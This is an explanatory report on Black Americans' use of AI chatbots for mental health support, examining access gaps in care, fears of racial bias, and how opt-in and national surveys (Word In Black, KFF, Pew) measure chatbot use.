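# Black Americans' Use of AI for Mental Health Support: Access to Care and Fear of Racial Bias

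## Black Americans' access to mental health care, and how surveys measure AI use

In December 2026, the news collaborative Word In Black reported that Black Americans turn to AI chatbots for mental health support because care is hard to reach. Summarizing the research in *WIB Report*, Gore (2026) wrote that they do so while fearing that the technology is racially biased.

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers in conversation. Mental health support means any use of a chatbot for information, coping advice or talking through distress, so it is much broader than therapy. A chatbot is racially biased if its output is worse or different for people of one race when the only relevant change is in race or a sign of race, such as a way of writing.

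The finding raises three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that Black Americans use chatbots for mental health support more than other people do. Showing this requires a comparison group, but Word In Black surveyed only Black adults, according to BlackPressUSA's *Black Community Perspectives on AI in Mental Health*. The second is that scarce care causes this use, which people's own explanations can support but not settle. The third is that the fear of bias is warranted, which depends on how the AI systems behave, and an opinion poll cannot measure that.

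The claim about cause can be true only if Black Americans have more trouble getting care than others, which is fairly easy to check. They certainly get less care.

### Who gets treatment

The best figures come from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a yearly federal survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) reports that in 2024, 38.5 percent of Black adults with a mental illness received treatment within the year, compared with 57.9 percent of White adults. Among adolescents who had been through a major depressive episode, 44.7 percent of Black adolescents and 67.7 percent of White adolescents received treatment. The survey defines treatment broadly, including hospital stays, outpatient visits, prescription medication, telehealth and care in a jail or prison.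 SAMHSA estimates mental illness among adults with a statistical model rather than from doctors' diagnoses, so the adult figures can include people whom no clinician has ever seen.

Black and White Americans differ on average in income, schooling and where they live, and any of these might account for the gap. SAMHSA tested that with odds ratios. The odds of treatment are the share of people who get it divided by the share who do not: 38.5 to 61.5 for Black adults, or about 0.63, and 57.9 to 42.1 for White adults, or about 1.38. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 0.45. After the agency's statisticians adjusted for age, sex, education, region, type of county and poverty, the ratio was 0.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.58. It had hardly moved, so those differences explain very little. (An odds ratio of 0.47 does not mean "half as likely."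 Going by the plain percentages, Black adults were about two-thirds as likely as White adults to get treatment.)

Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults*, which transcribes the federal tables for 2025, reports that 40.5 percent of Black adults with a mental illness received mental health treatment, compared with 50.9 percent of all adults with one. These figures look like a slight improvement on 2024. But SAMHSA reworded its questions in June 2024 to stress that it meant treatment for mental health, emotions or behavior, and it warns in *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* against comparing the 2025 treatment figures with earlier ones. Comparing Black adults with all adults also shows the gap less clearly than comparing them with White adults would, because "all adults" includes the Black, Hispanic and Asian adults whose treatment rates are lower.

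Black adults do not appear to have mental illness more often than White adults. From 2022 to 2024, 20.0 percent of Black adults had a mental illness in a given year, compared with 24.6 percent of White adults, according to SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025). The true difference may be smaller. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mental Health Care* (2024), from the health policy research organization KFF, cautions that clinicians may underdiagnose people of color because of a lack of culturally sensitive screening tools.

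### Insurance, cost and finding the right person

SAMHSA's adjustment did not account for insurance, an obvious possible explanation for the racial gap in treatment. In 2024, 10.1 percent of Black people under 65 had no health insurance, compared with 6.8 percent of White people, according to *Health Coverage by Race and Ethnicity, 2010-2024* (Hill, Artiga and Damico, 2026), which used census data. Among adults with serious thoughts of suicide, 53.8 percent of the insured received treatment, compared with 26.1 percent of the uninsured, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026).

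Lack of insurance can hardly be the main reason for the treatment gap. The uninsured rate is 3.3 points higher among Black people. If being uninsured lowers a person's chance of treatment by about 28 points, this difference lowers the Black treatment rate by roughly one point, out of a gap of 19. This rough calculation mixes figures from different populations. It also ignores the quality of coverage, since insurance is of limited use if no nearby therapist accepts it.

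Lack of insurance could play a bigger part in limiting Black Americans' access to mental health care. Congress cut Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, in 2025, and enhanced subsidies for private plans have since expired. The Congressional Budget Office expects the two changes to increase the number of uninsured people by more than 14 million in 2034. Hill and colleagues expect racial gaps to widen as a result, because Black people disproportionately get their coverage through Medicaid or the subsidized marketplaces. Uninsured Black people are also more likely than uninsured White people to live in a state that never expanded Medicaid and to qualify for no help. Ten states have not expanded the program, and most of them are in the South.

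In 2023, KFF surveyed more than 6,000 adults. Across all races, 44 percent of those who had received or sought mental health care for themselves or a child had difficulty finding a provider who could see them soon enough, and 41 percent had difficulty finding one they could afford. The racial difference was clearer when it came to finding a provider who could relate to their background and experiences. Forty-six percent of Black adults had trouble with this, compared with 38 percent of White adults. Among people who thought they or their children needed care but never looked for it, 21 percent of Black adults and 10 percent of White adults gave as a main reason that they did not expect to find a provider who shared their background.

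Black people made up 4 percent of active US psychologists in 2016 and 12 percent of the population, according to an American Psychological Association analysis cited by Black Health. CUNY ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York, puts the figures at 5 percent of practicing psychologists and 14 percent of the population. Black people make up an even smaller share of psychiatrists, at 2 percent. The Association of Black Psychologists' *Black Mental Health Workforce* puts their share of social workers at 22 percent. Clinical social workers also provide counseling, so a patient looking for a Black therapist has better prospects than the figure for psychologists suggests, although many social workers do other jobs.

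This evidence suggests that the explanation is an access gap, meaning a difference between groups in whether people who need care can find it, afford it and get treated. Black Health states flatly that the gap is one of access, but KFF's survey data only partly support that explanation. Among adults who rated their own mental health fair or poor, 39 percent of Black and 50 percent of White respondents said they had received services in the past three years. But Black adults in this group were no more likely than White adults to say they had gone without care they thought they needed (47 percent compared with 53 percent).

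About 29.5 million American adults had a mental illness in 2024 and received no treatment, and only 21 percent of them perceived an unmet need, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie*. Many untreated people may therefore not have sought care, but that doesn't mean they are well. Someone who assumes that a therapist will be expensive or won't understand them may never see therapy as something they need.

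### Distrust of psychiatric care

Some of the reluctance has a long history. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a mental illness, "drapetomania," to explain why enslaved people ran away. The American Psychological Association apologized in recent years for its part in perpetuating racism. Four years later, after an executive order from President Trump threatened the federal funding of institutions with diversity programs, the association suspended its requirement that training programs show a commitment to diversity in recruitment and hiring (Gore, 2025, *Psych Association Under Pressure, Ends Diversity Requirements*).

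Present experience probably matters more than either episode. Black adults report unfair treatment in health care more often than White adults do. Among adults of all races, KFF found that 41 percent of those who said a provider had treated them unfairly or with disrespect had gone without mental health care they thought they needed, compared with 18 percent of everyone else. Among people in fair or poor mental health, the figures were 67 and 40 percent. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot prove that the bad treatment came before the missed care or caused it. People with greater needs also see more providers, which gives them more chances to be treated badly.

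The treatment gap also exists among young adults with suicidal thoughts or behavior. Researchers at Cambridge Health Alliance and Harvard Medical School examined federal survey data from 2022 and 2023 on 3,729 adults aged 18 to 25 who had thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year. Fewer than half had received any mental health care. The rate was 19.9 percentage points lower for Black young adults than for White ones, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Racial gaps persist in mental healthcare for young adults with suicidal thoughts*. The gap could come from patients staying away, services failing to reach them, or both.

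### What a chatbot offers, and what it is not

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The same general-purpose chatbot that drafts a cover letter will also answer a message about panic attacks at any hour. Its developer may have added safeguards for such conversations, but did not design it to provide a course of treatment.

Developers design purpose-built mental health tools for people in distress, often around exercises from an established method such as cognitive behavioral therapy, and sometimes test them on patients. Few of these tools seem to be designed for Black users in particular. Jessica Gaddy, a therapist and the founder of Nia Noire Therapy and Wellness, told the newspaper AFRO that there is a gap in the market for applications that address Black people's cultural needs.

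Therapy is treatment by a licensed professional, who assesses the patient, follows a plan, has a duty of confidentiality and can lose the license. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) uses a similar definition when it surveys people about counseling or therapy. It counts only sessions with a mental health professional, such as a psychiatrist or clinical social worker, so talking to ChatGPT every night doesn't count, however much it helps. NCHS's *Mental Health Treatment Among Adults* (2026) reports that 14.0 percent of adults had received counseling or therapy in the previous year.

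The reasons people gave KFF for never looking for a provider help explain the appeal of general-purpose chatbots. Cost was the most common, cited by 37 percent, while 31 percent said they were too busy or could not take the time off, 21 percent were afraid or embarrassed, and 15 percent did not know how to find a provider. Chatbots have free versions, answer immediately at any hour, and require no referral. Users also don't have to confide in another person, though their privacy is limited because the company that runs the chatbot receives everything they say and does not owe them a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

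The 988 crisis line offers a free, immediate human alternative to AI, but in summer 2023 only 16 percent of Black adults told KFF they had heard a lot or some about it, compared with 21 percent of White adults.

Cost and waiting times also push White people toward chatbots. Access can explain why Black Americans would use them more only if Black Americans face greater obstacles to care. In KFF's data, the clearest additional obstacle is the difficulty of finding someone who understands them, and it is not at all clear that a chatbot solves that problem.

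### How surveys count AI use

Almost everything known about who uses chatbots for mental health support comes from surveys. Their percentages vary widely, partly because researchers recruit respondents in different ways.

In a probability sample, researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. The results can therefore represent everyone on the list, within a known range of error. The federal drug use and health survey works this way, although it leaves out people in jails and mental institutions and homeless people outside shelters. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteer or answer an open invitation. Word In Black's survey used this method, and The St. Louis American published a notice inviting Black Americans aged 18 and older to spend about five minutes answering questions on AI and mental health. People who respond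 may read Black newspapers more than most, spend more time online or hold stronger views about AI. Researchers can weight the answers to match the population's mix of ages and sexes, but not its interest in AI, which no census measures.

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that random sampling alone could produce. For a simple random sample, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the percentage written as a decimal and *n* is the number of respondents. At 50 percent, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points either way. If 120 of those people are Black, the margin for Black respondents is about 9 points. A national poll's results can therefore be much less precise for Black Americans than for Americans overall, unless the pollster deliberately recruits more Black respondents.

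Surveys with more complicated designs need more complicated formulas, but the principle is the same. For the 2024 treatment figures, SAMHSA puts the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would shift from one random sample to the next, at 2.01 points for Black adults and 0.95 for White adults. Multiplying by 1.96 gives margins of about 3.9 and 1.9 points. The Black rate is therefore roughly 35 to 42 percent and the White rate roughly 56 to 60 percent, so sampling chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Applying the same formula to Word In Black's opt-in sample of 764 respondents gives a margin of about 3.5 points, but that figure means little because the respondents were not chosen at random.

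*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. That is a share of AI users, not of all adults. If half of all adults used generative AI, about a sixth of all adults would have used it for mental health, and a headline could accurately give either figure.

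Survey results also depend on how the question describes the behavior. BlackDoctor.pro's *Black Youth Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* describes a survey by RAND, a nonprofit research organization, that asked young Americans about turning to chatbots for help when "feeling sad, angry, nervous, or stressed." An earlier RAND survey had put the share at 13.1 percent. The quoted words could describe an ordinary bad day. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7 percent of more than 24,000 students in England said they used chatbots for mental health support. The groups also live in different countries, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But a teenager who vents to ChatGPT after a fight with a friend might well answer yes to RAND's question without considering it mental health support.

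Survey results also depend on the time window, because a longer one counts more people. In a KFF survey, 23 percent of adults said they had received mental health services in the past three years, while the NCHS figure of 14.0 percent covers twelve months and a somewhat narrower set of services. Similarly, more people will say they have ever used a chatbot for support than will say they used one in the past month. Some polls measure opinions about chatbots, which people can hold without having used one. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that when Pew Research Center asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support, more Americans answered "hurt," with differences by race.

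A racial comparison therefore requires Black and White respondents to answer the same question, about the same time period, in the same survey. If the rates for Black and White adults come from different polls, a difference in wording alone could create an apparent racial difference or hide a real one.

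## The Word In Black survey reported in December 2026

The Insights and Research Division of Word In Black, a collaborative of Black news publishers, surveyed 764 Black adults between July 31 and September 4, 2026. It had recently run similar surveys on organ donation and food. AFRO American Newspapers' *Racial healing in Black America* (2026) presented another, which also covered mental health and trust in institutions.

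The division's research scientist, Christa Mahlobo, has spent more than eight years studying the psychological needs and behavior of Black Americans, according to her profile at the Local Media Association. Her doctoral research at Pennsylvania State University looked at what in adolescence helps Black Americans flourish as young adults, particularly their sense of ethnic and racial identity. As a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, she studied how the arts and humanities contribute to flourishing.

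Several outlets carried the AI findings in December, but their reports do not independently confirm one another. The Washington Informer ran an article by Gore, who writes for Word In Black. BlackPressUSA, crediting the Atlanta Daily World, ran the division's own account, in which the researchers call themselves "we."

### The questions and the people who answered them

The researchers asked respondents how they use AI in everyday life and how well they feel they understand it. They also asked whether respondents had turned to AI for mental health support, and why. Other questions covered whether respondents found AI trustworthy, accurate, kind and culturally appropriate, and whether they believe developers build, train and deploy it with Black communities in mind.

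The notice in The St. Louis American includes two sample questions. One is "Do you trust an AI chatbot in a crisis?" and the other is whether the people building these tools understand the reader's experience. The notice is undated, but it almost certainly belongs to this survey because it comes from the same division and covers the same subject and population. Before answering any questions, readers also saw in the notice that people increasingly look to AI for support "when things get hard." Readers who had done so had more reason to click than those who had never considered it.

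The division probably sent out the invitation the same way it did for its organ donation survey in fall 2025. Word In Black's *Technical Appendix WIB Organ Donation Report* (2026) describes recruitment through the networks of 10 partner publishers across the country. Each publisher received a marketing kit with banner ads, newsletter templates, social media posts and sample editorial copy.

The food survey shows whom this kind of recruitment reaches. Word In Black surveyed 1,249 Black Americans from April 22 to June 8, 2026, again with 10 partner publishers. The largest age group was 55 and older, with 557 people (45 percent). According to Word In Black's *At the Table Report*, 397 respondents (32 percent) held postgraduate or professional degrees, and 373 (30 percent) reported household incomes of $100,000 or more. The researchers weighted the results by age and region but not by education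 or income, so well-educated and well-off readers still had an outsized influence on the results.

If the AI survey drew similar respondents, its figures for AI use could be too low or too high, because older people tend to use chatbots less and educated people tend to use them more. It could also understate how often cost leads people to use chatbots. Households with incomes of $100,000 are more likely than most to have insurance and to be able to pay a therapist, so a sample full of them would include too few people who cannot afford care. The invitation's subject may have had the opposite effect by attracting people who had already tried a chatbot because they could not get care.

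Pew Research Center has shown that pollsters can survey Black adults alone without relying on volunteers. For *Black Americans and News* (2023), it surveyed adults who identified as Black from two online panels, both recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted the answers by education and party affiliation as well as age and gender. It also held nine focus groups with Black participants beforehand to work out what to ask. Word In Black did less to prepare its food survey. According to its *WIB At The Table Report Technical Appendix* (2026), the researchers reviewed the literature and wrote the questionnaire, then tested it on computers and phones with their own team and a group of publishers and editorial assistants. That should catch technical faults, but it is less likely to show where ordinary readers understand a question differently from the people who wrote it.

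### What the 70 percent figure measures

The most prominent number is that nearly 7 in 10 respondents use ChatGPT. BlackPressUSA's summary applies the figure to Black adults in general and lists uses that range from ordinary searches to help with mental health. The division's own sentence refers only to the Black adults surveyed and mentions no purpose, so the figure would include someone who uses ChatGPT only to find recipes.

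Many of the respondents who use ChatGPT may not use it often. Nearly 60 percent of respondents expect to use AI in daily life, about 10 points fewer than already use ChatGPT. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least about one in 10 respondents uses ChatGPT but doesn't expect AI to become part of daily life. Eight in 10 expect AI to change the world, which could include both people who look forward to the change and people who dread it.

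The introduction to the division's report says that "many" Black Americans use chatbots to deal with stress, anxiety, grief and the weight of discrimination. It gives no percentage, so "many" could mean a majority of the sample or a small minority. It also gives no figures for the reasons people gave, their trust in a chatbot during a crisis, or their worries about bias.

In March, a national KFF poll found that 21 percent of Black adults had used AI tools for mental health information and advice, as EMARKETER's *Black and Hispanic consumers are more likely to use AI* reports. If nearly 70 percent use ChatGPT, at most about three in ten of those users would have sought such help. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different samples, but it falls far short of the headline's apparent claim that most Black adults confide in a chatbot.

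### Whether lack of access sends people to chatbots

Gore's summary attributes the use of chatbots to gaps in access. The researchers asked people why they turned to AI, and the answers are useful. A person who says "I couldn't afford a therapist" is probably telling the truth, but might have used ChatGPT even if they had been able to afford one. People who can get care may use chatbots too, because a chatbot is available at two in the morning or because they want to rehearse what they will say at the next appointment.

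Asking users for their reasons also leaves out people who lacked care and did not turn to a chatbot. Suppose that 60 percent of users blame the cost of therapy, and 60 percent of non-users also find therapy too expensive. Cost then would not explain why only some of them used a chatbot. To find out whether lack of access leads people to chatbots, researchers would have to compare chatbot use among otherwise similar people with and without access to care. A better study would follow the same people over time to see whether those who lose their insurance start using chatbots more.

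The idea that poor access drives people to chatbots was also circulating before the survey began. In June, Word In Black's *The Algorithm May Not See You* (2026) reported that some people appeared to be turning to AI because they could not afford a doctor's visit, could not schedule an appointment or had no regular provider. It added that, according to national surveys, uninsured people, particularly Black Americans and young adults, were among the most likely to use it. Some readers of the article may have taken the survey a month or two later. The article could have helped them describe their own experience, or supplied an answer to a question they would otherwise have found hard. It also warned that AI can give inaccurate and even dangerous advice, which might have influenced their answers about trust.

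### What respondents distrust

According to Gore's summary, Black Americans fear racial bias in AI. But the researchers write that what they found "is not fear of the technology" but something specific, widely shared and carefully reasoned. Both descriptions can be right, because people can use ChatGPT every day and still doubt that it will treat them fairly.

However, the survey questions also cover whether a chatbot's developers had Black communities in mind, which is separate from whether its answers are racially biased. Developers could ignore Black users entirely and still produce a chatbot that answers everyone alike, or consult them at length and produce a biased one.

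Cultural fit is a separate issue from racial bias. A chatbot could give every user who is upset about a manager the same advice, to assume good intentions and talk it over calmly. A Black woman who has just described a racist remark from her manager might find that advice useless or insulting. Experiments that change only a patient's race, such as the one in *npj Digital Medicine* on psychiatric recommendations, cannot detect this failure because the answer doesn't vary with race. Asking Black users whether a chatbot is culturally appropriate might reveal it.

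The word "deploy" further broadens what the question covers. Word In Black's *Is AI Hurting Black America* (2026) covers a debate in which McCollum argued that the industry insists on building data centers in Black communities despite the harm to health and the environment. McCollum had started a petition against one planned for Landover, Maryland. A respondent who shares that view could say that companies do not deploy AI with Black communities in mind because of health harm from data centers, not because of anything a chatbot wrote. High distrust on this question would therefore be weak evidence that respondents had experienced bias in conversations with a chatbot.

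People who have used a chatbot for support can say whether it was kind to them, while others can only say what they expect. If the researchers asked both groups, an average of the answers would mix experience with expectation, so comparing the groups would be more useful. If users rated chatbots as kinder than non-users expected, it might be because experience eases distrust or because the most distrustful people never try one.

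### What the survey adds to national polls

The survey included 764 Black respondents, several times as many as a typical national poll of 1,000 adults would. Researchers can therefore compare Black adults by age or region more precisely than they could with a national poll. An opt-in sample is still a weak basis for these comparisons, but a large difference between two groups recruited in the same way may be more informative than the overall percentages.

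Pew's poll on whether chatbots help or hurt people had already found differences by race, and Yam reports differences by age as well. Word In Black adds detail about the experience of using a chatbot. The KFF figure counts people who sought mental health information and advice, which would include somebody looking up the side effects of an antidepressant. Word In Black's researchers name grief and discrimination among the troubles that people take to a chatbot, and they asked whether it was kind. If people are bringing their experiences of racism to a tool they suspect of racial bias, its answers to those messages in particular need testing, which a general count of users would not have shown.

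## National polls of adults by KFF and Pew

National polls allow a comparison between Black Americans and other Americans, which the Word In Black survey does not. KFF and Pew Research Center each asked adults in February 2026 about using AI for mental health support, and both found a racial gap.

KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2 and found that 16 percent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. The share was 21 percent among Black adults, 19 percent among Hispanic adults and 12 percent among White adults. Differences by age and insurance were larger. The share was 28 percent among adults under 30, 18 percent among those aged 30 to 49 and 8 percent among those 50 and older. It was 30 percent among uninsured adults and 14 percent among insured adults.

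KFF used a probability sample. It drew 1,019 respondents from a panel that the research company SSRS recruits at random and reached the other 324 through randomly generated prepaid cell phone numbers, selected to bring in more Black and Hispanic people.

The question covered several uses of AI besides confiding in a chatbot. Eleven percent of all adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and the same share had asked for advice or coping skills. Ten percent had compared treatments, and 7 percent had sought help deciding whether to see a professional. Nine percent, or a little over half of the 16 percent, had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. KFF does not report these uses by race, so it is unclear how many of the 21 percent of Black adults were confiding in a chatbot and how many were looking something up.

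### How big the racial gap is

The gap between Black and White adults in KFF's poll is 9 points. Its margin of error is larger than the 3 points that KFF gives for the full sample, because it depends on two smaller groups:

margin = 1.96 × √( *d* × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ] )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages written as decimals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of Black and White respondents. The design effect, *d*, measures how much the weighting and sampling plan increase uncertainty compared with a simple random sample. A simple random sample of 1,343 people would have a margin of error of about 2.67 points, so KFF's margin of 3 points implies a design effect of about (3/2.67)², or 1.26.

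KFF does not publish the numbers of Black and White respondents in this poll, so the figures here are estimates. After weighting, the sample was 12 percent Black and 60 percent White, which would be about 160 and 810 people. KFF made an effort to reach Black respondents, so the actual number of them may be higher, perhaps 200. A reasonable estimate for White respondents is 850.

With those numbers, the term for Black adults is 0.21 × 0.79/200, or about 0.00083, and the term for White adults is 0.12 × 0.88/850, or about 0.00012. Multiplying their sum by 1.26, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.068, or about 7 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 2 and 16 points.

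Even that margin may be slightly too small. For the 234 respondents who had used AI for mental health, KFF gives a margin of 8 points, which implies a design effect closer to 1.6. Using that figure would widen the margin on the racial gap to almost 8 points. The poll is good evidence that Black adults use AI for mental health more than White adults do, but its estimate of the difference is imprecise. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Black respondents. Interviewing 1,000 of them instead of 200 would cut the margin to less than 4 points, while doubling the number of White respondents would hardly change it.

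"Nearly double" is a fair summary of 21 percent compared with 12 percent, a ratio of 1.75. KFF rounds its percentages, so the ratio in its own data could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 1.9. Sampling error matters more, since under the same assumptions the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.5. Most Black adults, 79 percent, had not used AI for this purpose.

Pew's poll is more precise than KFF's. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its randomly recruited panel between February 17 and 23, and asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice." According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 15 percent of all Black adults and 7 percent of all White adults use them this way.

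| Percent of adults who use AI | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use (Pew) | 46 | 49 | 49 | 70 |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew) | 7 | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Companionship (Pew) | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Medical advice (Pew) | 18 | 21 | 23 | 39 |
| Mental health information or advice, past year (KFF) | 12 | 21 | 19 | not reported |

(Pew's figures for Asian adults represent English speakers only.)

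Pew's full report, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), lists 505 Black respondents, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, and 3,117 White respondents, with a margin of 1.9. Those margins apply to results near 50 percent. They shrink to about 3.5 points for the 15 percent figure for Black respondents and about 1.0 point for the 7 percent figure for White respondents. The margin on the gap between the groups is √(3.5² + 1.0²), or about 3.6 points. The observed gap is 8 points, so the true gap is probably between 4 and 12.

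Pew's data also suggest that the gap can be described as White adults using chatbots for emotional support less than Black, Hispanic and Asian adults do. The figures for those three groups are within 4 points of one another, which is too small a gap for the poll to be reliable evidence of a real difference. An explanation that applies only to Black Americans would not account for the similar Hispanic and Asian figures.

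About half of both Black and White adults use chatbots, so faster uptake among Black adults does not explain the gap in using them for emotional support. Dividing the share of adults who use chatbots for emotional support by the share who use them at all gives roughly 31 percent for Black chatbot users and 15 percent for White ones. The figure for Asian chatbot users is 24 percent, though a far larger share of Asian adults use chatbots.

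Of all adults, 10 percent told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, fewer than the 16 percent in KFF's poll. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, since someone who had asked ChatGPT about the symptoms of depression could say yes to KFF and no to Pew. The racial gap is about the same size in both polls, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either question's wording.

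### What users and the public think of it

In KFF's poll, 85 percent of people who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, although only 27 percent were very satisfied. Sixty-two percent of these users trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable mental health information, compared with 16 percent of people who had not used it for that. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to ask them about something so personal, so this difference does not prove that using a chatbot makes people trust it.

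Another 38 percent of users did not trust AI to give reliable mental health information, according to KFF's newsletter on health information. This suggests that the mix of use and distrust in the Word In Black survey is common among Americans generally. But KFF did not publish trust figures by race, and it asked about reliability, which people can doubt without suspecting racial bias.

Seventy-seven percent of all adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Even so, 41 percent of those who had used AI for physical or mental health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. Sixty-five percent of those who had uploaded such information were concerned about its privacy.

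Among people who used AI for mental health, 42 percent followed up with a mental health professional, compared with 58 percent of those who used it for physical health and followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of those who did not follow up about their mental health had probably looked up a term or asked for help falling asleep, and had no reason to take it further. Others may have tried to find a therapist and failed. KFF's published figures do not separate these groups, so the share who did not follow up is not a measure of how many people needed a therapist and settled for a chatbot.

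In June, Pew asked a separate sample of 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) gives the answers by race:

| Support with | Black: hurt | Black: help | Black: not sure | White: hurt | White: help | White: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 30% | 21% | 34% | 43% | 16% | 28% |
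| Depression | 25% | 16% | 40% | 39% | 14% | 34% |
| Stress | 21% | 23% | 36% | 31% | 19% | 33% |

The margin of error for the 349 Black respondents is 5.9 points (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Black adults were 10 to 14 points less likely than White adults to say chatbots "hurt", a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups differed by only 2 to 5 points in the share answering "help", which could be due to chance. Asian adults were the only group in which more people answered "help" than "hurt" on loneliness (37 to 25 percent).

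The results by age make it doubtful that Black adults use chatbots for support more because they are less worried about the harm. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49 percent of them said chatbots do more to hurt people who turn to them for loneliness, the highest share of any age group. Pew's question was also about users in general, so someone who believes that chatbots help most people with stress could still expect them to treat Black users worse.

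### Evidence that poor access drives use

The national polls offer some support for the link Gore reported between AI use and gaps in care. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health.

KFF also asked people who had used AI for physical or mental health why they did so. Nineteen percent said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18 percent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29 percent for cost and 38 percent for access, compared with 12 and 6 percent among those 50 and older. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports 32 percent for cost and 25 percent for access among users with household incomes below $40,000.

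A larger survey found a similar pattern by income. West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on health care costs, and Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between October and December 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14 percent said one reason was that they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 16 percent said they could not get access to a provider, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026). Being unable to pay was a reason for 32 percent of users in households earning less than $24,000, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more.

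Twenty-one percent in the West Health and Gallup survey said they had used AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. This reason could matter more among Black users, since Black adults report unfair treatment by providers more often than White adults do. But Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's account of the survey, breaks the reasons down only by age and income.

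The closest thing to a racial breakdown comes from a poll about social media. In May, KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults, including 435 Black and 1,355 White respondents, and asked those who use social media for health information why they do. Having no regular provider or being unable to afford to see one was a major reason for 23 percent of Black users, 12 percent of White users, 29 percent of Hispanic users, and 32 percent of uninsured users.

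KFF points out that the overall figure for social media, 17 percent, is close to the 18 and 19 percent who gave similar reasons for using AI. A similar racial split in the reasons for using AI would support the access explanation, but another finding from the same May poll gives good reason to doubt that there is one. KFF found that social media attracts people with lower incomes as a source of health information, while AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education. Black people who look for health advice on TikTok may therefore be in a different financial position from those who ask ChatGPT.

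People with poor access to care may also be more receptive to what a chatbot tells them. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust among those without regular access.

### Evidence against the access explanation

KFF found that use of AI for physical health did not differ by race, or even by insurance. Similarly, in Pew's February results, 21 percent of Black adults and 18 percent of White adults get medical advice from chatbots, a difference well within the margin of error. If a shortage of doctors led people to use chatbots, it should do so for physical health as well as mental health.

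The pattern is slightly less clear for broader measures of health use. In EMARKETER's January 2026 survey, 39.3 percent of Black consumers said they were likely or very likely to look up health information with AI, compared with 34.2 percent of all respondents. Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely to be chatbot health users* (2026) shows that 35 percent of Black adults and 29 percent of White adults in its June survey used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. That 6-point gap is about equal to its margin of error.

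The June survey also found that 48 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults, even though upper-income adults presumably have the least trouble seeing a doctor. One reason may be that much of this use depends on having already seen a doctor, as when people ask chatbots to explain lab results or tell them more about a diagnosis.

The access explanation could still hold for mental health care specifically. This care can be hard to get even for people who have a family doctor and decent insurance, and Black adults have particular difficulty finding a therapist who understands their background. If that difficulty explains the racial gap, the gap should appear in AI use for mental health and be small or absent in AI use for physical health, which is what KFF found. But the same pattern would appear if Black adults were simply more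 comfortable discussing their feelings with a chatbot than with a stranger, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Speed was the most common motive in KFF's March poll. Sixty-five percent of users said wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason, more than three times the share who named cost. Forty-one percent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36 percent felt more comfortable looking into health questions privately. In the West Health and Gallup survey, 71 percent wanted answers quickly and 67 percent were curious about what AI would say.

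People may want a quick answer because care is hard to get, as when the first available appointment is seven weeks away. Choosing a chatbot for its price is just as ambiguous. Twenty-two percent of adults, or about two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, told Pew that they do so because chatbots are low-cost or free. Many of them could surely afford a doctor but like not having to pay for one. KFF's question about being unable to afford a provider is a better test of access, and far fewer people said yes to it.

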